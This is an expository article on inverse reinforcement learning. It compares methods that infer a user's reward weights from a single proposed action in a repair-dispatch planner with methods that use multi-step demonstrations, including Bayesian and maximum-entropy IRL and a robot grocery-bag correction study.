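# Learning Reward Weights from One Corrected Action or from Multi-Step Behaviour

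## What a user's behaviour can reveal about reward weights

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what a person is trying to achieve from what they do. It matters for AI systems that plan by trading off several objectives, such as a dispatcher that weighs late repairs against wages, or a route planner that weighs travel time against distance and road quality. Such a system needs a numerical weight for each objective, and users can rarely supply one. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving, where a driver balances following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Showing someone how to drive is much easier than specifying these weights. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but neither felt able to write the weights down with any confidence.

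A designer who wants to learn the weights from behaviour can show the user what the system is about to do and ask for a single better action, or can watch the user act for a while. *Explanation through Reward Model Reconciliation using POMDP Tree Search* (Kraske, Saksena and colleagues, 2023) uses a single action. Its planner sends two repair workers to three sites with heating and cooling faults, and the user looks at one assignment and proposes another. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes and colleagues, 2023) instead infers what travellers want from a route by studying the trips they took. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) puts the size of that project at 110 million trips. A single action is easy to ask for, but many different weightings fit it. Longer behaviour can narrow them down, but it takes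 more effort from the user and leaves more room for misreading.

### Features, weights and trajectories

A planning problem of this kind consists of states and actions. A state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. In the repair problem, it covers which sites have faults, how long each fault has lasted and when the customers are at home. An action is what the system does at one time step, such as sending both workers to site 1. Actions change the state, often partly by chance. For example, one of the two workers fixes a mechanical fault only 80% of the time. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions over several time steps. A demonstration is a trajectory that the user produces to show how the task should go.

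A feature is a measurable aspect of an outcome. The repair problem has five: a late-repair penalty for each of the three sites and a wage cost for each of the two workers. The reward at a given step is the weighted sum of the features,

R(s, a) = w · f(s, a) = w₁f₁(s, a) + w₂f₂(s, a) + … + wₖfₖ(s, a),

where s is the state, a the action, f the list of feature values and w the list of reward weights. Kraske and colleagues set the penalty at −250 for a fault that has lasted three time steps at site 1 and at −125 for the other two sites, with wages of −5 and −4. Every weight starts at 1. A user who cares less about site 1 than the system does has a smaller first weight.

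*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) defends writing the reward as a weighted sum of features on the grounds that the computation stays feasible, people can read the result, and any nonlinearity can go into the features themselves. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this form can in principle represent any reward, because the true reward could itself be one of the features. That helps little when a designer has to pick the features before knowing what the user wants. The Google Maps results give some idea of how much accuracy the simple form loses. With the same learning algorithm, a simple linear reward reproduced 45.5% of driving routes exactly in a set of test cities, while a reward that combined a neural network with sparse linear terms reproduced 50.3%. Work on single corrections usually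 accepts the simple form and assumes that user and system agree on the features and differ only in the weights.

### Q-values and beliefs

An action can affect later rewards as well as the current one. For example, sending out both workers costs 9 in wages now but may avert a penalty of 250 later. Planners therefore compare actions by their Q-values. An action's Q-value is the total reward expected from taking it now and acting as well as possible afterwards. Most planners also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1.

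The reward is a weighted sum at every step, so its total over time is a weighted sum too. Barreto and colleagues derive this by fixing the policy π that takes over after the first action:

Q^π(s, a) = E[w · f₀ + γ w · f₁ + γ² w · f₂ + …] = w · E[f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …] = w · F^π(s, a).

Here E is the expected value and fₜ is the features t steps ahead. The weights move outside the brackets because they are the same at every step. F^π, the part left inside, lists the expected future total of each feature: the late-repair penalty at site 1, the late-repair penalty at site 2, and wages.

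There is a complication. A Q-value assumes the best possible later actions, and which actions are best depends on the weights. The full expression is

Q(s, a; w) = max over π of w · F^π(s, a).

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that only the penalties at sites 1 and 2 matter, and that the system can either send both workers to site 1 or split them. If it splits them, it can later favour either site.

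| First action and later plan | Site 1 total | Site 2 total | Value at weights (1, 1) | Value at weights (0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both to site 1 | −50 | −100 | −150 | −125 |
| Split, then favour site 1 | −125 | −50 | −175 | −112.5 |
| Split, then favour site 2 | −175 | −20 | −195 | −107.5 |

At equal weights, the system sends both workers to site 1. If site 1's weight is halved, splitting the workers becomes better, and the best plan after the split also changes. The Q-value of splitting is then −107.5, whereas changing the weights but keeping the old plan would give −112.5. An algorithm that tests candidate weights therefore has to replan for each candidate, or at least approximate the result of replanning.

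The example so far has assumed that the state is known, but in Kraske and colleagues' problem the system receives only unreliable reports. A working site produces an "ok" report with probability 0.7, and a faulty site still produces one with probability 0.1. The system therefore keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states. If it starts with a 50% chance that a site works, one "ok" report raises that to 87.5%. The Q-value then uses the belief in place of the state, and later actions can depend only on the reports received. The feature totals become averages over the possibilities, and the weights multiply them as before.

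### The inverse problem and the scale of the weights

Planning derives actions from reward weights, and the inverse problem is to infer the weights from the actions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect it with revealed preferences in economics, and add that research on eliciting preferences has mostly dealt with single-step decisions. A proposed action in a planning problem falls between single-step and multi-step behaviour. The user makes only one choice, but a user who thinks ahead considers its later consequences, so the choice is evidence about Q-values and thus about the whole future trade-off. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning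 with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat such an answer as a trajectory of length one.

Suppose the user in the example proposes splitting the workers. If the user always picks the best action, the weight on site 1 must be at most two thirds of the weight on site 2. Every pair of weights in that range explains the proposal equally well. All the weights that could explain the observed behaviour form the set of consistent weights, and the shape of this set determines how much ambiguity is left.

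Evidence that consists only of best actions cannot reveal the overall scale of the weights. Multiplying every weight by the same positive constant multiplies every Q-value by that constant, so the ranking of the actions and the best later plans stay the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this positive linear scaling. (The constant must be positive because zero would make all actions equally good and a negative number would turn penalties into rewards.) For example, weights of (1, 1) and (10, 10) lead to identical decisions everywhere. Only the ratios between weights matter, so a designer can set the scale by convention, for instance by holding one weight at 1.

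The ambiguity would be far larger without the weighted sum. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour alone identifies an unrestricted reward function only up to a "state-dependent potential". Roughly, adding a bonus for entering a state and subtracting it on leaving changes no decision. A short list of fixed features removes most of this freedom, because the reward can include such bonuses only if the features can express them.

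### How reliably the user chooses

Real users do not always pick the best action. The usual model is the Boltzmann-rational user, who picks better actions more often:

P(a | s, w) = exp(β Q(s, a; w)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; w)),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. The parameter β (beta) measures how reliably the user chooses. At β = 0 every action is equally likely and the user's behaviour carries no information about the weights. As β grows very large, all the probability moves to the best action, or is shared among the best if several tie. In between, the size of the gap matters. At weights (1, 1) the two first actions in the example have Q-values of −150 and −175. A user with β = 0.01 picks the better one 56% of the time, a user with β = 0.1 does so 92% of the time, and at β = 1 mistakes practically vanish.

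The logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities equals β times the difference between the two Q-values. Rawat and Rust conclude that even perfect knowledge of how often a person picks each action reveals only the differences between Q-values, not their absolute level. No record of choices can separate the scale of the weights from β either, since weights of (10, 10) with β = 0.01 produce the same 92% as weights of (1, 1) with β = 0.1. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, also notes that rescaling the reward and the noise together leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

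Skalse and colleagues prove that if the designer knows β, the choice frequencies of a Boltzmann-rational user determine the scale of the reward weights, because the user makes fewer mistakes when they think more is at stake. Their result assumes unlimited data, but a single proposed action gives no choice frequencies. Estimating β takes a separate step. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, gave people four known rewards to pursue, with five rounds of feedback for each, and fitted β to the results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that some such calibration is unavoidable.

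The formula applies directly to a single proposed action. For a demonstration, one multiplies the probabilities of the choices at each step. Rawat and Rust describe two explanations for why a user departs from the apparent best action. Economists derive the formula for a person who always chooses the best option, but partly for reasons an observer cannot see, while one early strand of inverse reinforcement learning treats the departures as errors. Both explanations give probabilities of the same form, so an observer cannot tell from the formula alone whether the user made a mistake or had a good private reason.

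### How precise the weights have to be

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the designer wants the weights for. Kraske and colleagues want to explain a disagreement. Their user has to approve the system's assignment and wonders why both workers are going to the same site. The system searches for weights that would justify the user's alternative, then tells the user which objective they seem to weight differently. A rough estimate is enough if it identifies the right objective and whether the user gives it more or less weight than the system does, and the system's own weights don't have to change.

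Improving the system's next decisions requires more, since the weights must rank actions correctly in the situations the system will meet, but they still need not be the user's own. The algorithm in Abbeel and Ng searches for a policy whose expected feature totals are close to the expert's. If the totals nearly match, the two policies earn nearly the same reward under any weights of limited size, including the expert's unknown ones. Their guarantee therefore concerns performance, and they acknowledge that the algorithm may never recover the true reward. The Google Maps study similarly measured whether its routes matched the ones people took, and accuracy rose by 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers.

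Recovering the weights themselves is the most demanding aim. Bajgar and colleagues mention studies of what motivates mice in a maze and of what drivers prefer, where researchers want to know the reward itself. They also show that once the system knows one action beats another in some state, asking about that state again cannot improve its choice there, but can still sharpen its estimate of the weights. Precise weights also matter when conditions change. In the example, weights of (1, 1) and (0.7, 1) both lead to the two workers going to site 1, but they can lead to different choices on another day with other faults. Rawat and Rust describe a study of the Danish car market, where taxes on new cars had long been high and had hardly varied. Because there was little past behaviour under lower taxes to copy, the economists had to estimate what buyers wanted before they could predict the effect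 of a lower tax.

Researchers have proposed three approaches to collecting user input. The first asks the user for a single proposed action, which takes little time and may already show where the user's choice differs from the system's. The second considers several steps together, because later choices can rule out weights that fit the earlier ones. The third extends one correction over the following time steps, which gives the system a longer trajectory to learn from while still requiring only one brief input from the user.

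## The case for a single proposed action

Suppose a dispatcher approves repair assignments one at a time. The system proposes sending both workers to site 1, but the dispatcher expected one of them to go to site 2. The dispatcher can name that alternative in a moment, because they already have it in mind. To give a demonstration, they would have to plan several time steps by hand while the faults go unrepaired.

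People also tend to ask about plans by naming an alternative action. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) reports a user study on three small planning problems in which the vast majority of questions were contrastive, such as "why did you do A rather than B?" Here B is a proposed action, so a system that can learn from it needs no further input from the user.

A rough estimate of the user's weights is enough for an explanation, and the user can reject a bad explanation on hearing it. The system can start from its own weights, since a user who accepts most of its assignments probably has similar ones. Kraske and colleagues therefore pick the weights that differ least from the system's among all those that fit the proposed action. They call the approach "one-shot" and describe the result as a coarse estimate.

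There is some evidence that people also explain plans in terms of small differences. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a study in which participants explained a plan to a teammate whose map might differ from theirs. When the researchers asked them to give as little information as possible, most of their explanations matched the minimal ones the theory predicts.

### From one action to a set of weights

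The method starts from the system's current belief b, its weights w_sys, the action a_sys that it chose and the action a_user that the user proposed. It then solves this problem:

minimise ‖w − w_sys‖₁

subject to Q(b, a_user; w) ≥ Q(b, a_sys; w) and w ≥ 0.

The method minimises the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes in the weights. If one weight falls by 0.3 and another rises by 0.1, the distance is 0.4. The first constraint requires the user's action to be at least as good as the system's under the new weights. The second stops a penalty from turning into a reward.

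The user doesn't have to say what they would do next, because the planner fills in the best later actions under the candidate weights. This saves the user effort, but the method assumes a follow-up plan the user may not have had in mind.

The constraint is awkward to handle directly, because the Q-values come out of a planner and have no simple formula. Kraske and colleagues therefore move it into the objective as a penalty:

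U = ‖w − w_sys‖₁ + c · L,

where c sets how heavily a violation counts. Their printed definition of L is −max(|Q(b, a_sys; w) − Q(b, a_user; w)|, 0), which cannot be what they intend. An absolute value is never negative, so the "max" has no effect, and the minus sign makes U smaller as the two Q-values move apart in either direction. With a large enough positive c, the search could lower U without limit by making the system's action look better and better. The definition that matches the constraint is

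L = max(Q(b, a_sys; w) − Q(b, a_user; w), 0).

This is zero once the user's action is at least as good, and otherwise equals the remaining gap. Dropping only the minus sign would give the same answer, because the smallest change that satisfies the constraint makes the two actions tie. The error affects anyone who implements the formula as printed, but it doesn't undermine the method.

The value of c matters too. In the invented two-site example from the previous section, sending both workers to site 1 scores 25 more than splitting them, and the smallest weight change that closes this gap is 0.333. With c = 0.01, the penalty for leaving the gap open is only 0.25, so the search would keep the system's weights and provide no explanation. Any c above about 0.0133 avoids this. Kraske and colleagues say only that c should ideally be set so that the original constraint holds.

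Kraske and colleagues minimise U with the cross-entropy method, which searches by repeated sampling. Each round draws many candidate sets of weights from a probability distribution, computes U for each, keeps the best few and fits the next round's distribution to them. The candidates gradually cluster around a good solution. The method needs no gradients, so it suits a function like U, which depends on a planner's output. They restrict the samples to positive weights.

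Every candidate needs its own Q-values, which are infeasible to compute exactly. In the repair problem, each of two workers can go to any of three sites or stay behind, which makes 16 possible actions. Each site then produces one of four status reports, which makes 64 possible combinations. Looking three steps ahead already involves about a billion sequences of actions and reports. *DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) reduces this number by sampling. Its planner draws a fixed number of scenarios, each consisting of a possible starting state and a list of random numbers that determine the outcome of every chance event. It then considers all the actions, but only the reports that occur in those scenarios. With 500 scenarios, which worked well on some of the paper's large test problems, there are about two million sequences to consider.

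The drawback is that the Q-values are estimates. Ye and colleagues prove that the best policy their planner can find in the sampled tree is close to optimal, given enough scenarios. Kraske and colleagues instead need the gap between the Q-values of two particular actions, one of which the planner has rejected. An error in either Q-value shifts the point at which the actions tie, and thus the weights reported to the user. The method is meant for approving decisions in real time, but Kraske and colleagues give no running times.

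### The repair-dispatch example

Their one worked example comes from a simulated run of 16 time steps. At step 5 all three sites have faults, and the system chooses action (1, 1), which sends both workers to site 1. The user proposes (2, 1), which sends worker 1 to site 2 and worker 2 to site 1. The method returns these weights:

| Feature | System's weight | Estimated user's weight | Base amount | Amount after weighting |
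|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late repair, site 1 | 1 | 0.680 | 250 | 170 |
| Late repair, site 2 | 1 | 1.007 | 125 | about 126 |
| Late repair, site 3 | 1 | 1.000 | 125 | 125 |
| Wage, worker 1 | 1 | 0.999 | 5 | about 5 |
| Wage, worker 2 | 1 | 1.000 | 4 | 4 |

The total change is 0.328, nearly all of it at site 1. Kraske and colleagues turn this into a message that begins "You seem to value the penalty at Location 1 at 70%", meaning 70% of the system's value. They suggest the message could remind the user that site 1 carries a higher penalty than the other two, which the user may have forgotten or never known.

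Under the estimate, site 1 still matters most to the user, but about 1.35 times as much as site 2, whereas the system treats it as twice as important. Site 1 starts with twice the penalty of the other sites, so a late repair there still carries a penalty of 170 after the change, compared with about 126 at site 2.

"At most about 70%" would also be a more accurate message than a definite 70%, because the method stops at the tie, where the user would have no reason to prefer their own proposal. If site 1's weight is the only one that differs, a user who really prefers (2, 1) must put it below 0.68, but the proposal doesn't show how far below.

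The user's weights may also not differ from the system's at all. Worker 2 alone fixes any fault with probability 0.9. If the two workers succeed or fail independently, adding worker 1 at site 1 raises the chance of a repair to between 98% and 100%, depending on the fault. At site 2, where nobody else is going, worker 1 would have at least an 80% chance of making the repair. These figures suggest that the user's action is better even under the system's own weights, unless the customer at site 2 is out or the repair there can safely wait. Kraske and colleagues do not report the two Q-values, and they note that a "sub-optimal approximate algorithm" produced the run. Penalties of 125, the amount for sites 2 and 3, followed at steps 7, 8 and 9. A single random run is not conclusive, but part of the 0.68 may reflect a planning error that the method has attributed to the user.

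### Why only one weight moved

The concentration on site 1 follows from the choice of distance. Suppose that the actions after the first stay fixed, and let D be the list of differences between the feature totals of the system's action and those of the user's. The system's action is then ahead by the gap g = w_sys · D. Changing weight i by some amount changes the gap by that amount times Dᵢ. A total change of size B can therefore close at most B times the largest |Dᵢ|, and it closes that much only if all of it goes to the feature with the largest difference. The smallest change that produces a tie is

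g / max |Dᵢ|.

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) uses a more general form of this rule, in which the divisor depends on how one measures distance.

In the two-site example, the differences are 75 at site 1 and −50 at site 2, so the gap is 25. The gap can be closed by cutting the site 1 weight by 25/75 = 0.333 or raising the site 2 weight by 25/50 = 0.5. Combining the two requires a total change between these values. Minimising the L1 distance therefore gives weights of (0.667, 1). Minimising the straight-line distance would give about (0.77, 1.15), and minimising the largest single change would give (0.8, 1.2).

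The first weight is two thirds of the second in all of these answers, so they describe the same preferences, because only the ratios between weights affect decisions. Lowering the first weight is equivalent to raising the second only because there are two features. The repair problem has five, so lowering site 1's weight and raising site 2's imply different trade-offs with site 3 and with wages.

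The second claim would explain the dispatcher's proposal equally well. If only the totals for sites 1 and 2 differ between the two actions, the reported tie at 0.680 and 1.007 implies that the actions tie whenever site 2's weight is about 1.48 times site 1's. A user who agrees with the system about site 1 but gives site 2 a weight of 1.48 would therefore be just as ready to propose (2, 1). The method does not choose these weights because raising site 2's weight by 0.48 is a larger change than cutting site 1's by about 0.32. The dispatcher may have been worried about an elderly customer at site 2, but the message they hear is about site 1.

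Even that preference for site 1 depends on how the designer wrote the problem down. Because every weight starts at 1, the L1 distance measures proportional changes. The designer could equally have counted late repairs as the features and used 250 and 125 as the weights, without changing the plans or the user. Closing the gap would then require lowering site 1's weight by about 81 or raising site 2's by only about 60. The smallest change would be at site 2, so the message to the user would be about site 2.

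The usual remedy is to penalize each change at its own rate. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019), a paper on explaining the outputs of predictive models, discusses an L1 distance that divides each change by how much that factor typically varies. Applying this to reward weights would require some idea of how much users differ on each objective, which a designer with a single proposal doesn't have.

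More than one weight can change for several reasons. If two features have equally large differences, any division of the change between them is equally small. A weight can fall only to zero, so another weight has to change to close any remaining gap. Replanning under new weights can also change the totals. The stray values of 1.007 and 0.999 in the estimate probably come from replanning or sampling noise, and they are too small to report to the user.

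Designers choose the L1 distance largely because it tends to give short answers. Fritz and Bukhsh (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation*, chose it for that reason and because it keeps the computation linear. In one of their examples, a user asks why the cheapest generator in a small network was running at only 234 megawatts when it could have supplied at least 400. The smallest change that would have raised its output to that level was an increase in demand at one location from 140 to 190 megawatts, with all other demands unchanged. This explanation is easy to understand and describes the model accurately. An estimate of a user's preferences must also match the user's real weights, which may differ from the system's in several places at once.

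### Inverse optimisation

The smallest-change principle predates its use with planners. In *Inverse Optimization*, Ahuja and Orlin (2001) take an optimisation problem and a desired solution, and look for the smallest change to the costs that makes that solution optimal. In one example, a transport authority wants drivers to spread across a road network in the most efficient way. Drivers choose the routes with the lowest cost to themselves, so the authority adds tolls. Minimising the L1 distance between the original and new costs gives the lowest total toll that achieves the desired traffic. Ahuja and Orlin prove that if the original problem is a linear programme, with linear costs and constraints, then the inverse problem under the L1 distance is too, so standard software can solve it.

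Kraske and colleagues apply the same idea to reward weights, with two differences. One is that Ahuja and Orlin require the desired solution to beat every alternative, whereas Kraske and colleagues compare the user's action only with the system's. In the repair problem, that is one of 15 possible comparisons. The estimated weights could make (2, 1) as good as (1, 1) while a third action, such as the same split with the workers swapped, beats both. The weights would then justify the user's objection to the system's action but not the action the user proposed.

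The other difference is that the user specifies only the first step of a solution. Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*, distinguish inverse optimisation, which takes a complete solution as given, from counterfactual explanation, which takes only some property that the solution should have. They consider counterfactual explanations harder to compute. A proposed action is such a property, because many plans begin with it. The best of those plans may change as the weights change, and the constraint is then no longer linear. Kurtz and colleagues also criticise earlier definitions that require only one optimal solution to have the desired property, since other solutions without it may be equally good. The same problem arises with the tie in the repair example.

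The survey *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) calls a formulation classical if the observed decision must be exactly optimal, and data-driven if it may be somewhat off. The most common classical objective keeps the answer close to a prior estimate, which is the role of w_sys in Kraske and colleagues' method. According to the survey, the classical form is mostly used by designers who set prices or incentives and choose the target decision themselves. Researchers who estimate preferences from behaviour tend to use the data-driven form, because real decisions are noisy. Kraske and colleagues estimate preferences but use a classical constraint, which assumes that the user's proposal is exactly optimal. If the dispatcher's proposal was a slip, the method will still find weights that make it optimal.

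Treating w_sys as a prior estimate also gives the smallest change a statistical meaning. Suppose that before the proposal a designer thinks a user's weights become exponentially less likely as their L1 distance from the system's grows. If the proposal then rules out every set of weights under which the system's action is strictly better, the method returns the most probable remaining set. This is a reasonable best guess for a typical user who mostly agrees with the system, but it will be too close to the system's weights for an unusual user.

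### How far the estimate can be trusted

Kraske and colleagues acknowledge this last point, writing that the estimate does not always approximate the user's weights well, especially when those weights are far from the system's, and that it is difficult to make a precise estimate from one action at one belief. The two-site example shows how large the error can be. Users with weights of (0.6, 1), (0.2, 1) and (0, 1) would all propose splitting the workers, and the method would report (0.667, 1) for each of them. It would correctly report that the last user values site 1 less than the system does, but would put their weight at two thirds of the system's when they don't care about site 1 at all.

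The method also returns an answer when no sensible one exists. Weights of zero make any two actions tie, so the constraints can always be met. Suppose a user proposes an action that does worse than the system's on every feature. The only non-negative weights that could justify it are all zero, which would imply that the user has no objectives. More likely, the user has a different belief about which sites have faults. An estimate close to zero is therefore a warning sign, and a designer could have the system respond with a question instead of an explanation.

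Kraske and colleagues call their example a proof of concept and say the approach needs more thorough evaluation. They tested it on one decision, with a proposal they wrote themselves, and did not compare it with other inverse reinforcement learning methods. They also did not check whether a person who made that proposal would recognise the 70% as their own view. They suggest repeating the exchange, with the user commenting on each explanation and proposing further actions, and expect that several rounds could make the estimate more accurate. They leave this to future work, along with the option of updating the system's weights.

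The nearest evidence from users comes from route planning. Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni (2021), in *Explaining Path Plan Optimality*, let users draw the path they had expected on a map of a university campus with easy and hard terrain. Their program finds the smallest set of terrain patches that would have to change type for that path to be the best. They tested the explanations on 19 people with experience of planning software. After seeing these explanations, participants guessed which of two new paths was faster with a median accuracy of 80%, compared with about 65% for people who had been told only how much longer their path would take. *Why Did My Robot Choose This Path?* (2024) also reports, from a short user study of off-road navigation, that explanations based on inverse optimisation helped people understand the planner.

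The campus study also shows that the smallest change is often not unique. For five questions, Brandão and colleagues found 1, 2, 2, 6 and 22 equally small explanations. Participants who saw all of them did no better than those who heard only the difference in travel time, and the researchers suspect that the number of alternatives overwhelmed people. This supports giving the user one short explanation even when several are equally good. But the participants were learning about the system's map, for which any correct explanation will do. When an explanation is a claim about the user's own priorities, the choice among equally small explanations matters.

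### Explaining with a whole path

*Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg, 2024), which shares two authors with the 2023 paper, uses a different kind of input. In its example, a drone searches a grid for a missing person and earns small extra rewards for visiting cells of interest. The user draws an entire alternative path, which the program treats as a fixed sequence of actions. The program then computes the expected feature totals of both plans and explains the difference between them. The weights are known throughout and the program does not try to infer the user's, so the paper does not address the weaknesses of the 2023 estimate.

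It does show why a designer might want to compare features before inferring any weights. In the first of its two case studies, finding the person is worth 500 and visiting the cell of interest is worth 3. After the drone has found the person, the user asks why it didn't go to the cell of interest first and then to the person. The user's path would have scored 334 on that run instead of 270, but the user now knows where the person was. Averaged over all the places where the person might have been, the feature total for finding them is 0.731 for the system's plan and 0.296 for the user's path. The proposed explanation gives the user this comparison.

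A system that assumed the user had different weights would have been badly wrong here. With both plans held fixed, the smallest L1 change that makes the user's path as good as the system's raises the reward for the cell of interest from 3 to about 336. The system would tell the user that they value the cell more than a hundred times as highly as they had indicated, when they only had the benefit of hindsight. In the second case study, the user asks for a cell that the drone cannot reach on its battery, and no change of weights could make that path possible.

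Asking the user for a whole path makes the comparison with the system's plan uneven. The plan responds to what the drone observes along the way, while the user's path is fixed, so part of the plan's advantage comes from its flexibility. Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg call the fixed path a substantial assumption, since a real user would probably change course on learning something new. The single-action method avoids this problem because the planner supplies flexible later actions for both the user's proposal and its own. Kraske and colleagues would like future methods to account for how users respond to new information while still asking for only limited input.

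## The case for several steps read together

Suppose the dispatcher moves worker 1 from site 1 to site 2. They may care little about site 1, or intend to send both workers there at the next step. The proposed action is the same in either case, and only the next action shows which explanation is right. People with several objectives often have to pursue them in turn, so a single step towards one objective can look like indifference to the others.

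In the invented two-site example, a second step can add a lot of information or very little. With site 2's weight fixed at 1, a dispatcher who splits the workers and always chooses the best action must give site 1 a weight between 0 and 0.667. If they then favour site 1, the weight must be at least 0.6, which leaves a tenth of that range, while if they favour site 2, it must be at most 0.6, which removes a tenth. The second step is most useful when the first step made it seem unlikely.

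### Scoring a trajectory action by action

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat every action as a separate piece of evidence about the reward. Their approach starts from a prior, which gives the probability of each possible reward before any observation, and multiplies it by the probability of each observed action. For reward weights w, this gives

P(w | trajectory) ∝ P(w) · ∏ᵢ exp(β Q(sᵢ, aᵢ; w)) / Zᵢ(w),

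where i numbers the steps. Each factor is the Boltzmann formula for one choice, with Zᵢ(w) as its denominator. A single proposed action is the case with only one factor.

As an example of the product, suppose a designer initially considers three weightings equally likely and sets β to 0.1. The dispatcher splits the workers and then favours site 1.

| Weights (site 1, site 2) | Chance of splitting | Chance of then favouring site 1 | Product | Probability after first action | Probability after both |
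|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 5% | 14% |
| (0.64, 1) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 34% | 62% |
| (0.2, 1) | 0.996 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 61% | 24% |

After the first action, the most probable dispatcher hardly cares about site 1, but after the second, the most probable dispatcher cares about site 1 nearly two thirds as much as site 2.

To justify multiplying the probabilities, Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person's choices depend only on the current state, not on the time or on what happened earlier. The steps are still connected, because each Q-value includes the rewards expected from later steps. For the assumption to hold, the state has to include everything the person is responding to. A dispatcher who sends out worker 1 because it is worker 1's turn breaks the assumption unless the state records whose turn it is.

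The Zᵢ terms change with the weights, so a program has to recompute them for every candidate set of weights. Ramachandran and Amir combine them into a single constant and treat it as irrelevant to their sampling algorithm. A program that followed this literally would favour any reward that raises the Q-values of the observed actions, even if it raises those of all the other actions equally. In the repair problem, where every feature is a penalty, the estimated weights would move towards zero.

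The result is a probability for every set of weights, whereas the smallest-change method gives only one set. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the average reward to the most probable one, which can be unrepresentative because the distribution typically has several peaks. They also prove that a system should plan with the average reward if its goal is to act well on average, given what it knows.

### Scoring a trajectory as a whole

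Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign a probability to the entire trajectory at once. If actions have certain outcomes, the formula is

P(ζ | w) = exp(w · f(ζ)) / Z(w),

where ζ is the trajectory, f(ζ) is its list of feature totals and Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · f) over all possible trajectories. Trajectories with equal total reward are equally probable, and the probability rises exponentially with the reward.

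Many probability distributions over trajectories would reproduce a person's average feature totals. Ziebart and colleagues derive the formula by choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy, which favours some trajectories over others no more than those totals require. To fit the weights, the algorithm compares the person's average total for each feature with the total the model predicts, and adjusts the weights until the two agree. The performance guarantee from Abbeel and Ng then applies.

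The two formulas can disagree when, for example, two roads leave a town and one later forks, giving three equally good routes to the destination. A driver who chooses action by action takes each road half the time, so the unforked route has a probability of 50% and the other two have 25% each. The whole-trajectory formula gives each route a third. If drivers used the three routes equally, an action-by-action learner would wrongly infer that the forked road is more attractive.

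Whole-trajectory scoring favours actions with many good continuations, even though the person can follow only one, because an action's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the trajectories that begin with it. At weights (0.5, 1) and β = 0.1, splitting the workers has a probability of 85% under the first formula and 90% under the second, because two good plans begin with a split. Whole-trajectory scoring also needs an approximation when outcomes are random, and Ziebart and colleagues assume that chance has only a limited effect on behaviour. This assumption is more plausible for a road network than for repair workers who sometimes fail and sites that send unreliable reports.

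Ziebart and colleagues compared the formulas on 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The whole-trajectory model predicted at least 90% of the route's distance on 53.0% of the 7,403 test trips, against 50.4% for the action-by-action model and 43.1% for predicting the fastest route. Both models were trained on complete trips, so the comparison doesn't measure the value of seeing several steps. It does suggest that the choice of formula matters less than learning drivers' preferences at all.

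### The grocery-bag study

Reading several corrections one at a time can mislead the learner as well as lose information. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) studies two robot arms that carry a full grocery bag towards a wet area on the right of a table. The user wants the bag on the left, without squeezing or stretching it, but can push only one arm at a time. The first push therefore deforms the bag until a second push moves the other arm too.

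The reward is a weighted sum of four features: reaching the right area, keeping the bag's shape, avoiding nearby objects and taking a short path. The program spreads each push over the robot's planned path to produce a new trajectory. A series of K pushes gives trajectories ξ₁ to ξ_K, which Li and colleagues interpret in three ways.

The independent reading gives each new trajectory a score, equal to its reward minus a charge for departing from the robot's current plan. It exponentiates the scores and multiplies them. The final reading scores only the last trajectory, which it compares with the robot's original plan. The sequence reading uses a quantity that Li and colleagues call accumulated evidence:

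D(ξ₁, …, ξ_K; w) = Σₜ αᴷ⁻ᵗ R(ξₜ; w) − λ Σₜ ‖aₜ‖².

Here aₜ is the force of push t, α sets how much the earlier trajectories count, and λ is the penalty on effort. The first sum includes the intermediate trajectories because users are unlikely to crush the bag just to save a push. The second sum counts against weights that would make some of the pushes unnecessary.

The probability of the whole series is proportional to exp(D). To normalise it, Li and colleagues divide by the value for the best possible series, which gives exp(D − D*(w)), where D*(w) is the highest accumulated evidence that any K pushes could achieve under weights w. A set of weights therefore scores well if the person's pushes were close to the best possible under those weights. To find D*, the program tries many random timings and optimises the pushes for each. It does this in advance for every candidate set of weights,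 so the robot can update its estimate during the task.

In both studies, the researchers chose the weights themselves. They explained the priorities to each participant, showed a trajectory that met those priorities, and asked for the best possible corrections with the least effort. The learner then had to identify those weights from a short list.

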